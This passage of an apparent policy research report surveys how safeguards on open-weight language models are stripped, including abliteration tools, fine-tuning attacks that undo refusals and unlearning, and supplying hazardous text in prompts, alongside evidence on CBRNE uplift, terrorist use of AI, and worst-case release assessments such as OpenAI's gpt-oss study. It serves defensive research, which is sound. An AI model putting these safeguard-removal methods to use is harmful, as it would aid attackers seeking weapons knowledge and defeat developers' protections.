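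The developer of one tool for stripping guardrails said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The developer has an interest in these figures, and the download count doesn't measure the number of users, since one person or automated system can download a model many times.

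Copies of popular models with their refusals removed appear online less than three days after the originals, according to CBS News. Tech Against Terrorism found copies advertised as an Alibaba model without refusals within a day of that model's release. Its researchers ran one of them on a laptop, and it complied with requests about a biological toxin and explosives. The maker of the tool used to remove refusals said he needed only 90 minutes to do so for Google's Gemma 4. Google called this a known problem "facing all open models".

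Because copies without the refusals appear so quickly, refusals that hold up well in tests protect the public for a few days. After that, they protect it only from people who don't look for another copy.

People also have legitimate reasons to use stripped models. Security researchers use them to study attacks, and police could use them to simulate terrorist plots, experts told NPR in a report republished by WXXI News. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face objects to treating "abliterated" as another word for "harmful", because refusals also block useful work. His point is fair for most uses of these models, but it doesn't address the few that involve weapons.

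### Measuring tamper resistance

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone can undo any safeguard in a model's weights with enough further training on enough data. The realistic aim is to increase the amount of training and data required. A claim that a safeguard resists tampering is therefore incomplete unless researchers also report how much tampering it withstood and what the model could do afterwards.

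Suppose that H(t) is the model's score on a test of hazardous behaviour or knowledge after someone has spent an amount t of further training on it, and G(t) is its score on a test of general ability. Its tamper resistance can then be written as:

T = the smallest t for which H(t) ≥ H* and G(t) ≥ 0.9 × G(0)

H* is the level of hazard that counts as a successful attack, often the score of the same model without the safeguard. The second condition, the limit that Hossain and colleagues used, excludes attacks that wreck the model. A higher T means a stronger safeguard.

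The choice of H* can change the result a great deal. For example, a protected model might score 30% on a hazard test where an unprotected one scores 70%. If further training raises the protected model's score to 50% after 100 steps and to 70% after 5,000, one researcher could truthfully report that the protection lasted thousands of steps, and another that half of it was gone after 100.

Comparisons of test length also depend on whether training is measured in steps or examples. A step is one adjustment of the weights, based on a batch of examples that can vary in size. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained their protected models for 10,000 steps of 16 examples each, or 160,000 examples, counting repeats. Tests of an earlier defence ran for up to 500 steps of as many as 128 examples each, or at most 64,000 examples. The newer test was 20 times as long in steps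 but perhaps only two and a half times as long in examples.

T is also hard to measure because it describes the successful attack that takes the least effort, and a tester can try only some of the possible attacks. A successful attack shows that T is no higher than some value, but a failed one may only mean that the tester chose poor settings. Defenders' own tests therefore tend to overestimate T. Casper and colleagues report that papers proposing defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while the best defences in outsiders' tests have withstood only around several hundred steps.

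Refusals that withstand several thousand steps of further training may still not deter anyone. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length could take minutes and cost tens of dollars. If so, computing time is a trivial obstacle, and the attack depends mainly on whether the attacker can get suitable training data.

### Training refusals to resist change

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) introduced TAR, the best-known early attempt to make safeguards last. Ordinary safety training rewards a model for refusing. TAR also simulates an attacker who trains the model further, and adjusts the weights so that this attacker makes less progress. Tamirisa and colleagues applied it to both refusals and knowledge about weapons, and called it the first method that held up under the tests they considered.

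According to O'Brien and colleagues, Qi and colleagues re-examined the method in 2024 and found that it resisted further training poorly, and that the protected model wrote less fluently and did worse on unrelated subjects. Casper and colleagues cite the same work to explain why early claims were fragile. Results depend heavily on the attacker's training settings, so a defence can look strong because the tester picked settings that suit it. A safeguard that survives one kind of tampering can also fail against another. A defence of this type learns from simulated attacks, which real attacks may not resemble.

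Hossain and colleagues tried to address the first of these problems by testing 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and tampering method, and keeping the most damaging result. They tested five protected versions of Llama 3 8B published by the defences' inventors, and applied seven defences to three models themselves. An undefended Llama 3 8B had a worst-case harmfulness score of 0.88, an average of 0.85 under malicious tampering, and a general knowledge score of about 0.45.

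| Defence | Result in TamperBench |
|---|---|
| TAR, as its inventors published it | Worst case fell to 0.76, but general knowledge fell to 0.18 before any tampering |
| TAR, as Hossain and colleagues applied it | Average fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model, with no effect on the other two |
| CRL | Average unchanged at 0.85 in the published version, though it helped somewhat against harmless further training |
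| CTRL and T-Vaccine | Average still 0.70 or higher, while general knowledge on the Llama models fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 |
| Booster, RSN-Tune and SDD | Within 0.04 of the undefended average on two of the models |

The names in the table refer to different training methods. The model trained with TAR lost 27 points on a test of general knowledge, more than half of its score. Hossain and colleagues attribute eight of those points to its failure to answer in the requested format and the rest to wrong answers. Part of its lower harmfulness score may therefore come from its being a worse model. Few developers would publish a model that had lost so much general knowledge for so little benefit.

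These methods do better against weak tampering. In one trial, Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to a short training run on mostly harmless data and tuned the defence, Booster, against it. Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every configuration they tried still ended at 0.82 or higher. A defence like this might help a company that adapts a model carelessly, because its training run would resemble the weak attack, but an attacker would train for longer.

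Models that resist further training can also be attacked in other ways. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that such models still held harmful knowledge that simpler methods could bring out, and proposed a defence that accounts for one of those methods. This defence may well help, but like earlier ones it covers only the attacks its inventors had in mind.

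### Why apparent forgetting can be reversed

If the refusals can't be protected, a developer could instead try to remove the dangerous knowledge itself, an approach researchers call unlearning. After ordinary training, the developer trains the model further so that it no longer produces a chosen body of knowledge but keeps the rest of what it learned.

One leading method, circuit breaking, changes the pattern of numbers that passes through the model's layers as it processes text. Training keeps the pattern for harmless text as it was, but pushes the pattern for hazardous text in a direction unrelated to the original. This is meant to scramble the information that later layers would have used to answer. After this training, the model does badly on tests of the hazardous subject, so the knowledge appears to be gone.

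Refusals usually haven't lasted once a model's weights are public. O'Brien and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that further training rarely alters a model's underlying abilities. It tends to add a thin "wrapper" over them, which a little more training on a related task removes. A model can therefore seem to have lost an ability it still has, and restoring that ability is much quicker than training it from scratch.

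An experiment in *Deep Ignorance* supports this explanation. O'Brien and colleagues further trained models that had undergone circuit breaking for dangerous biology, using ordinary encyclopedia articles, and the protection quickly stopped working. The articles were unrelated to biology, so they can't have taught the models the answers, and the models must have kept the knowledge all along.

Fast relearning is the usual sign that knowledge remains in a model after unlearning. A model that recovers a whole subject in a few dozen training steps is recalling it. According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have consistently undone the leading unlearning methods within a few dozen steps. They leave open whether better algorithms could change this or whether training after the fact can't remove some kinds of knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) takes the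 more pessimistic view that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

Circuit breaking still reduces the harmful information an unaltered model provides, and it is useful in combination with another method. If it is the only protection on published weights, people can undo it by altering the model, just as they can undo refusals.

### Keeping hazardous text out of pretraining

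A model can't provide information it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea at a larger scale than earlier open research by training several models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion came from general web pages, and the last 50 billion included more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of questions and answers.

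The filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms that another AI model had extracted from papers on dangerous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, passed without further checks. The rest went to a classifier, a small model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to estimate whether a document was hazardous. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms.

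The list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in two test collections, but only 58% of the documents it flagged in one collection and 44% in the other were hazardous. The proportion must be lower on the open web, where hazardous documents are much rarer. The stricter filter removed 8.4% of about 410 million web documents, or roughly 35 million, and most of those were probably harmless. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter because they worried more about missing hazardous text than about losing good text.

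They measured the result with biology questions that are harmless in themselves but close to the knowledge an attacker would want. The published set was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, when random guessing should score 25%. They therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. They also ran a version that hid the four options and checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability.

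| Filter | Hazard test, options shown | Hazard test, options hidden | General knowledge | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Term list only, throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Term list, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Term list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

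The filtered models did about as well as random guessing when the answer options were hidden. When the options were shown, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, which could reflect real knowledge or skill at answering multiple-choice questions. Filtering reduced general ability only slightly, by at most 1.7 points on the general knowledge test.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from papers on the hazardous topics. The models resisted substantially throughout, and the researchers put their resistance at more than ten times that achieved by the best methods applied after training. Training on encyclopedia articles, which had undone circuit breaking, had no effect on the filtered models, as one would expect if they really lacked the knowledge.

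The barrier is still modest in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They place more hope in the scarcity of good training material. The papers they used came from a research project whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous text would be harder to assemble. This is plausible, but nobody knows how good such a collection would have to be.

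The models were also small and weak by current standards. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered version answered half the original hazard questions correctly, and never turned the models into chatbots. A model a hundred times larger might learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question, and mention that Wallace and colleagues (2025) found one form of filtering ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how much they filtered or how, so it is hard to tell whether that failure came from the method or the way OpenAI applied it.

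### When the information is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that appears in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions on hazardous biology and asked filtered models each one with and without the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The models did well when they had the summary. Filtering therefore gives little protection against someone who already has the right text, or who connects the model to a search tool that can find it.

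O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the search tool without the model, so the model may add little. But finding a paper is easier than understanding it, so a model that explains the paper to a novice does add something. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model without knowledge of a subject may also search it badly. Human experts search more effectively than novices because they know what to look for. Researchers had not directly tested whether the same is true of large models.

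Circuit breaking partly made up for this weakness. Models with both protections did badly on the questions even when given text containing the answer, and they resisted some other attacks better than models with either protection alone. None of the models withstood an attacker who first trained the model further and then supplied that text.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about dangerous biology instead of none. They had another AI model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and mixed the results into the last phase of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and often raised scores on the hazard tests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false papers taught the models the subject's vocabulary, which helped them to guess.

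### Ignorance without refusal

Filtering training data reliably affects which facts a model can supply, but not how readily it complies with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with those of two other groups who had filtered out toxic and generally harmful text. Those groups' models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise facts because they come from a small number of documents, whereas rudeness or compliance with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular document.

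Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raised a related objection in a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times. He said a model that has never seen dangerous material may be "naive" and fail to notice when someone is using it for a malicious purpose. If he is right, a filtered model could refuse fewer weapons requests than an unfiltered one but give vague or wrong answers to the rest. It would then rank as less safe on a benchmark that counts refusals, even though an attacker would get less from it. The best design for an open release is probably a filtered model with ordinary refusal training, tested for both refusals and the accuracy of its answers.

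*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) also raises a political objection, arguing that a filter able to remove a hazardous subject can remove a historical event or a viewpoint just as well. Users couldn't easily restore the missing knowledge, which makes filtering attractive as a protection against biological weapons but would make it equally attractive to a censor. This is a good reason for developers to disclose what they remove, but not a reason against filtering out virology methods.

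### Newer methods

Several later methods try to keep the advantages of filtering while losing less useful text or making relearning slower.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes a less wasteful way to filter training data. Unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that accepts or rejects whole documents has to discard a lot of good material or let some hazardous material through. Filtering by token can remove the unwanted passage and keep the rest of the document. This would help most in subjects where hazardous and ordinary content appear side by side.

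*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) addresses mistakes in labelling. Its method reserves some of the model's weights for the hazardous subject and, during training, directs what the model learns from text labelled as hazardous into those weights. The developer can then erase them before publishing the model. On a model trained on Wikipedia, this gave a better balance between removing knowledge of biology and keeping other subjects than either of two data filters, one that removed only biology articles and one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The method also worked better than filtering when some labels were wrong.

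The largest reported gain in resistance comes from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026). The researchers filter the training data and also interrupt ordinary training with steps that adjust the weights to make the model worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. They measured how much further training on medical papers a model needed before it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. At one billion parameters, a model trained with both methods needed over 20 times as many tokens as one trained with filtering alone.

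The twentyfold factor is large, but it comes from a model about a seventh the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, and medicine stood in for hazardous knowledge. Stronger suppression also makes the model somewhat worse at the text its developers want to keep. Glarou and Jaggi report that this trade-off improves as models get larger, which is encouraging because most safeguards have to work on models hundreds of times bigger. Outside testers will have to confirm the result before anyone relies on it, given what happened to TAR.

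*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) has an even more ambitious goal, which is to let developers release a model that remains useful but can't acquire a particular ability later, even from new data that has nothing in common with the data they used to protect it. An open release would need this property because attackers choose their own data.

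Methods that work during pretraining don't have to find and destroy knowledge the model already has, as later methods do. But a developer who discovers a gap in the filter after a training run may have to repeat the whole run, and none of these methods affects models already in circulation.

### Explosives and chemicals

*Deep Ignorance* and *DETER* removed biology and medicine. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes filtering whole documents as highly effective against CBRN-related abilities in general, but it singles out *Deep Ignorance*. Whether filtering would work for explosives and chemical weapons has to be judged mainly from the reasons it worked for biology, and some of those reasons don't apply to them.

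A list of technical terms found nearly all of the relevant biology papers because writing about laboratory methods in virology rarely avoids those terms. Text about explosives is harder to filter this way. The chemistry shares much of its vocabulary with mining, farming, fireworks and school lessons, and explosives appear in news reports, military histories and novels as well as in scientific papers. A list strict enough to catch most text about explosives would also discard a great deal of harmless text, and a looser one would miss too much.

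The science of explosives is also harder to separate from the rest of chemistry. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering gives durable protection when it removes an entire scientific or engineering field, but not when it removes a niche topic, such as explosives within chemistry. A developer could remove all of chemistry, which might be acceptable in a model for translating documents or answering legal questions, but would be a serious loss in a general-purpose model. The model might also lose neighbouring subjects, just as the stricter filter in *Beyond Data Filtering* removed three of them to get rid of biology.

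If the developer keeps ordinary chemistry in the training data, a capable model might work out some of the filtered material from general principles. Language models can infer facts that no single training document states, and Casper and colleagues list the emergence of unsafe abilities from harmless data among the problems researchers don't yet understand. The risk should grow as models get better at reasoning, so a filter that was adequate for one generation of models could fail for the next, even if the data stays the same.

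Supplying a filtered model with the missing text is also a more serious problem for home-made explosives and improvised chemical weapons. These generally require less knowledge than a biological weapon, so a shorter text could make up for what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues rest much of their hope on the scarcity of training material, but scarcity would also be a weaker barrier for these weapons because people have written about them in so many places.

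Military chemical agents are a more promising target. Knowledge about them is specialised, has a distinctive vocabulary and is needed by few ordinary users, so in this way it resembles the biology that O'Brien and colleagues removed. Token-level filtering or a reserved set of weights might separate it from the rest of chemistry with a tolerable loss of other knowledge. To test this fairly, researchers would train matched models with and without the material, check whether the filtered one could still do ordinary chemistry, and measure how much further training it took to restore the missing knowledge.

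Models in the July pilot refused requests about explosives more reliably than those about any other subject, at around 80%, but explosives are probably one of the subjects where filtering would help least. Protection against these requests therefore rests mainly on the model's refusals, which anyone can avoid by downloading a copy that has had them removed.

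## Does a failed refusal bring someone closer to a weapon?

When a model answers a request it should have refused, the user gets closer to a weapon only if the answer is correct, adds something they couldn't easily have found elsewhere, and is something they could act on. Refusal tests such as FORTRESS and BioTIER measure whether models answer. To find out whether an answer is correct and new, experts have to check it and compare it with other sources. Evidence that a person could act on it has to come from a trial with real people, or from a real plot in which investigators can trace what the model contributed.

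Plenty of evidence shows that models answer requests about these weapons, but there is much less evidence on whether their answers are accurate. Only one large public trial has tested whether novices can do more in a laboratory with a model's help.

### The search-engine objection

People who doubt that a failed refusal matters often argue that the information is already online. If so, the model provides little uplift, meaning it adds little to what a person could achieve with other available sources.

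The objection has some merit, because models learn largely from published text. In *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, Pearl (2026) mentions members of the jihadist group Boko Haram who reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping and then used them in an attack. He suggests that a reputable book would probably have helped them too.

A published source is no use to someone who can't find it, understand it or tell it apart from bad advice. A model can collect scattered material, explain it at the user's level and answer follow-up questions. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism disputes the objection that the information is already public. He argues that a would-be attacker may gain more from many small corrections and from encouragement over a long conversation than from one decisive piece of information. That is plausible, but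 it makes uplift very hard to measure, because the help is spread across many answers. Models also make confident mistakes, and the users who most need help are the least likely to notice them.

Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure uplift in its July pilot by comparing the models' answers with web searches. For each request, software ran equivalent searches and compiled what a competent person could have found in a similar time. Graders then judged what the model had added. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer on a CBRNE subject that went beyond the search results. These 15 include the nine models that also gave an accurate answer detailed enough to act on.

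This is better than asserting that the information is or isn't online, but "beyond public sources" here means beyond what one automated search found in a limited time. Someone with several weeks and a good library might find more, and a weaker search program would make every model look more dangerous.

The organisation's account of the pilot describes the search comparison in some detail but omits who judged the answers' accuracy and how often the judges agreed. A count of models with "at least one" such answer is very sensitive to grading mistakes. Suppose each model gave 20 substantive answers on CBRNE subjects, and the graders wrongly passed 2% of them as accurate. The chance of at least one mistake per model would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, so we would expect mistakes in about nine of the 27 models. The pilot's nine may all be real, but readers need to know how carefully the graders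 checked the answers.

"At least one" also doesn't show how often a user would get such an answer. If each of 20 requests had a 4% chance of producing an answer that beat the search results, about 15 of 27 models would do so at least once. If the grading was sound, the count does show that some of these models hold accurate information and sometimes give it out. Even rare answers matter for an open-weight model, because someone who removes the refusals can get the same information much more reliably.

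### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on whether people can act on a model's help comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them access to an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone, with goals but no instructions, on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

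The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The researchers assessing the results didn't know which group each sample came from. Because both groups had the internet, the trial directly tests the search-engine objection, at least for biology.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
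|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The models made no detectable difference to the trial's main outcome, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. But only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, too few to support a firm conclusion. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

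They therefore pooled the results from all five tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that access to the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. If the assumptions behind the analysis are right, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

For a task that 20% of novices complete with the internet alone, that range means the success rate with the models could be anywhere from 15% to 52%, with a middle estimate of 28%. The models could therefore slightly lower a novice's chances, leave them unchanged, or more than double them. The estimated probability of at least some benefit was about 86%. It would be wrong to cite the trial as proof that models don't help, or to cite 1.4 as a measured uplift.

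The trial gives little support for the idea that a modest gain on each task would multiply over a whole project. If three tasks each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, and nothing else changed, the chance of completing all three would rise almost threefold. But the same analysis directly estimated a 1.32-fold gain for the full core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

Partial progress is a more convincing reason for concern. Participants with models did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. The trial stopped after eight weeks, but a determined attacker could continue, so someone who got further in that time might eventually finish.

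The models gave useful step-by-step directions for growing cells, but they often got the details wrong on a task that required analysing DNA sequences. Participants who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

### How far the trial applies to open models

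Participants in the trial didn't have to set up a laboratory, acquire materials or combine the separate tasks into one project, as an attacker would. In other ways the trial was harder than a real attempt, because participants had no outside help, couldn't study between sessions, and had only four hours' training in using AI models. Hong and colleagues say their results shouldn't serve as a worst-case estimate.

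The trial's largest limitation is the age of its models. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only in the last few weeks. If open-weight models lag the best closed ones by four months to a year, they reached roughly that level between late 2025 and the summer of 2026. The trial is therefore a reasonable guide to what a novice could have done with an open-weight model at that time, but the best open-weight models of late 2026 could provide more help.

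Written tests can't show how much closer a failed refusal brings someone to a weapon. Hong and colleagues found that models from 2025 did very well on tests of practical laboratory knowledge without helping novices much in the laboratory. They suggest that novices, unlike the experts who write the questions, often don't know what to ask and can't spot a wrong answer. Reflection AI's open-weight Beam scored about twice as high as human experts on one such test, but this doesn't show that a novice with Beam would do better than an expert.

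### The dispute over hands-on skill

Many people who discount the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons argue that making such weapons requires tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. In their view, a model can provide a procedure but can't give a beginner the judgement to carry it out.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in the RAND report *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that this barrier is weaker than safety assessments assume. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and past efforts to document how to produce viruses. From these they conclude that a model can describe much of what a goal-directed project needs. They then questioned three models from 2024, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and report that the models gave accurate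 guidance on recreating a live virus.

If that is right, the knowledge is already in released weights that nobody can withdraw. But accurate guidance doesn't show that a beginner could follow it. The researchers also held the conversations themselves, so they could steer the models in ways a novice might not.

The man in the Norwegian case made his explosive years before chatbots existed. His success suggests that a determined person can manage difficult practical work without a teacher, but also that such a person may not need a language model. We also can't tell from one success how many others tried and failed, and skill at making explosives may not transfer to growing viruses.

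Both sides can cite the laboratory trial. Growing cells is supposed to require the kind of skill that people learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. This is probably Brent and McKelvey's best reply. They could add that a committed attacker might spend far more than 156 hours in the laboratory.

Sceptics can answer that the other core tasks were harder than experts expected, and that 94% of the participants never completed the sequence despite having a working laboratory. The barrier looks uneven, since some skills are easier to pick up than experts thought, but a project fails if the person gets stuck on any essential one.

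### What attackers choose to use

Even if a model could help a novice make an advanced weapon, terrorists might not try to make one. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, argue that terrorists generally favour methods that are cheap, reliable and simple. When terrorists experiment, they mostly find new uses for ordinary things. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s, but hasn't yet shown that it can use them in a serious operation. Glazzard and colleagues expect AI to make terrorists' existing activities more efficient without giving them much new capability, and they warn that focusing on hypothetical catastrophes takes time away from other threats.

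Hadley accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion about open-weight models. He argues that terrorists should find a model stripped of its safeguards attractive by the sceptics' own criteria. It is cheap, easy to use and adaptable, and no company can monitor or cut off someone who runs it on a private computer.

Both arguments can be right, since a terrorist could readily adopt a model stripped of its safeguards and use it to plan an ordinary bombing. Terrorists' preference for simple methods is a good reason to expect that most misuse won't involve pathogens. It offers no reassurance about explosives and firearms, which are the simple and proven methods. It also doesn't apply well to the rare attacker who wants mass casualties above all else and might choose a biological weapon because a model made one seem possible.

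Other analysts also expect gradual change in ordinary attacks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that terrorists will rely mostly on commercial and open-source tools and that the effects will accumulate. Clara Broekaert and Colin P. Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, conclude that AI makes the worst cases more severe but the more likely cases only moderately more severe, although small gains can add up.

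These forecasts are hard to prove wrong because they allow for almost any pace of change. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors (Belfer Center, October 2026), is more useful because it makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack might happen. Most of them can't be tested until such an attack happens.

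### Recorded cases

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a list of publicly known incidents in which people used AI to help plan or carry out terrorism and other extremist or mass violence. By July 2026, the list had more than 30 cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

A person whose death is linked to a model might still have died if the model had refused. In November 2025, for example, a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi killed at least a dozen people. According to The National, the plotters' engineer had researched explosives with both ChatGPT and YouTube. He may have learned something essential from the chatbot, but he may also have learned it from the videos or already known it, so it is unclear how much the chatbot helped.

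GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, says it is hard to determine what AI contributed in such cases. In one of its examples, a person accused of throwing a home-made bomb onto subway tracks in New York claimed to have "used AI" to help make it. Such a claim is weak evidence unless investigators can find the conversation and compare it with the device.

The evidence of interest in using AI for weapons is clearer. GNET (2026) cites findings from Tech Against Terrorism and the University of Cambridge that Islamic State and Boko Haram have promoted AI for uses including propaganda, attack planning and explosive design. In the summer of 2025, hundreds of ChatGPT users asked how to make poisons or biological weapons, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Pearl summarises. Most requests were about poisons. Specialists who later reviewed the conversations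 reportedly judged some answers dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned the users.

That is notable evidence about accuracy, because a closed model gave these answers to real users while its safeguards were in place. It isn't evidence that any of the users intended an attack or could have carried one out. Some of the requests must have come from curiosity, fiction or bad jokes.

Intent is even harder to judge when the user is an expert. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including in biology and conventional weapons. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that five of Anthropic's case studies involved researchers doing advanced biology with possible weapons uses, and that the company banned their accounts.

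Anthropic couldn't tell whether the work was legitimate, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, and chose to be cautious because missing a real threat could do so much harm. In a passage quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, it describes the people involved as working scientists, and it doesn't claim that they meant any harm. The five cases therefore can't be counted as attempts to build biological weapons. They do suggest that the people best able to use a model's help in biology may already have much of the skill that novices lack.

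### Why misuse of stripped models is hard to see

The best-documented of these cases involve ChatGPT and Claude, which are closed models. The companies that run closed models keep records and look for misuse, so this doesn't show that attackers prefer them. Anthropic describes its case studies as the most notable it found, not as typical misuse, so they can't be used to estimate how often even Claude is misused.

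There is very little evidence that extremists use stripped models. Tech Against Terrorism's October report identified one extremist chatbot but found no other evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models, according to CBS News. This finding presumably refers to stripped models, since the organisation lists more than 30 cases involving AI tools in general.

A self-described National Socialist made the chatbot by removing an open-weight model's safeguards and giving the model a persona, then charged $14.88 for access, a price that refers to neo-Nazi number codes. LBC reports that the chatbot answered questions about explosives and biological toxins. The case shows that an extremist saw a market for such a product, but not that a customer used it to plan an attack. The Counter Extremism Project, which monitors extremist groups, has also reported that someone in a pro-Islamic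 State chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research a bombing, though as with the New York suspect, this is only a claim.

When someone runs a stripped model at home, no company sees the requests, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Police might find saved conversations on a seized computer, and attackers sometimes talk about their methods. But police usually seize a computer only if they already suspect its user, who may have deleted the conversations. Court cases also appear months or years after the events, and stripped copies of capable models have become common only recently.

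The lack of known cases is more reassuring if such use would be likely to become public. Suppose attackers had used stripped models in ten plots, and each case had a 10% chance of coming to light. The chance that the public had heard of none of them would be about 35%. With 100 such plots, it would be less than one in 10,000. On that assumption, the lack of known cases makes widespread use in plots very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a handful. If the chance of discovery were only 1%, even 100 plots would all stay hidden more than a third of the time.

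## How do developers decide whether an open-weight model is safe to release?

Copies of popular open-weight models with the refusals removed appear within days of release, so a developer deciding whether to publish a model has to assess how it could help an attacker once it no longer refuses. The refusal rate is a poor measure of this, because a model that refuses a request may still be capable of answering it.

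Developers have often judged whether an open-weight model is safe to release by how often the finished model refuses unsafe prompts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. The paper, by OpenAI researchers, studies the company's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, and is the first full example of the alternative, a worst-case assessment.

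### What a worst-case assessment involves

The developer first chooses which harms to consider and describes an attacker, including the attacker's skill, budget and access to data. It then modifies its own model as that attacker would, at a minimum by removing the refusals. More thorough developers also train the model further on the dangerous subject and give it tools such as web search. Experts or automated graders then test the altered model, and the developer compares the results with those of other models and with a danger threshold it set in advance.

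If C is a model's score on a test of dangerous capability, the worst case W is:

W = the highest C that any alteration within the attacker's means can produce

A developer can judge W, the new model's worst case, by two standards. The absolute standard is whether W is below the danger threshold D. The marginal standard is whether W is much higher than B, the worst case for the best model that people can already download. Comparisons with closed models provide less direct evidence. If a careful evaluation has already found a closed model to be below D, an open model that scores lower on the same tests is probably below D too.

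As with tamper resistance, a tester can try only some of the possible alterations, so every measured W is a lower bound. How close it is to the true value depends on the skill of the team that tried to make the model dangerous. A large company attacking its own model can outdo most real attackers, but a small developer with little experience of this kind of training could publish a low W that somebody else soon exceeds.

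### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, and the study concentrates on the larger, gpt-oss-120b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company first wanted to know whether attackers could train the model to reach its "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

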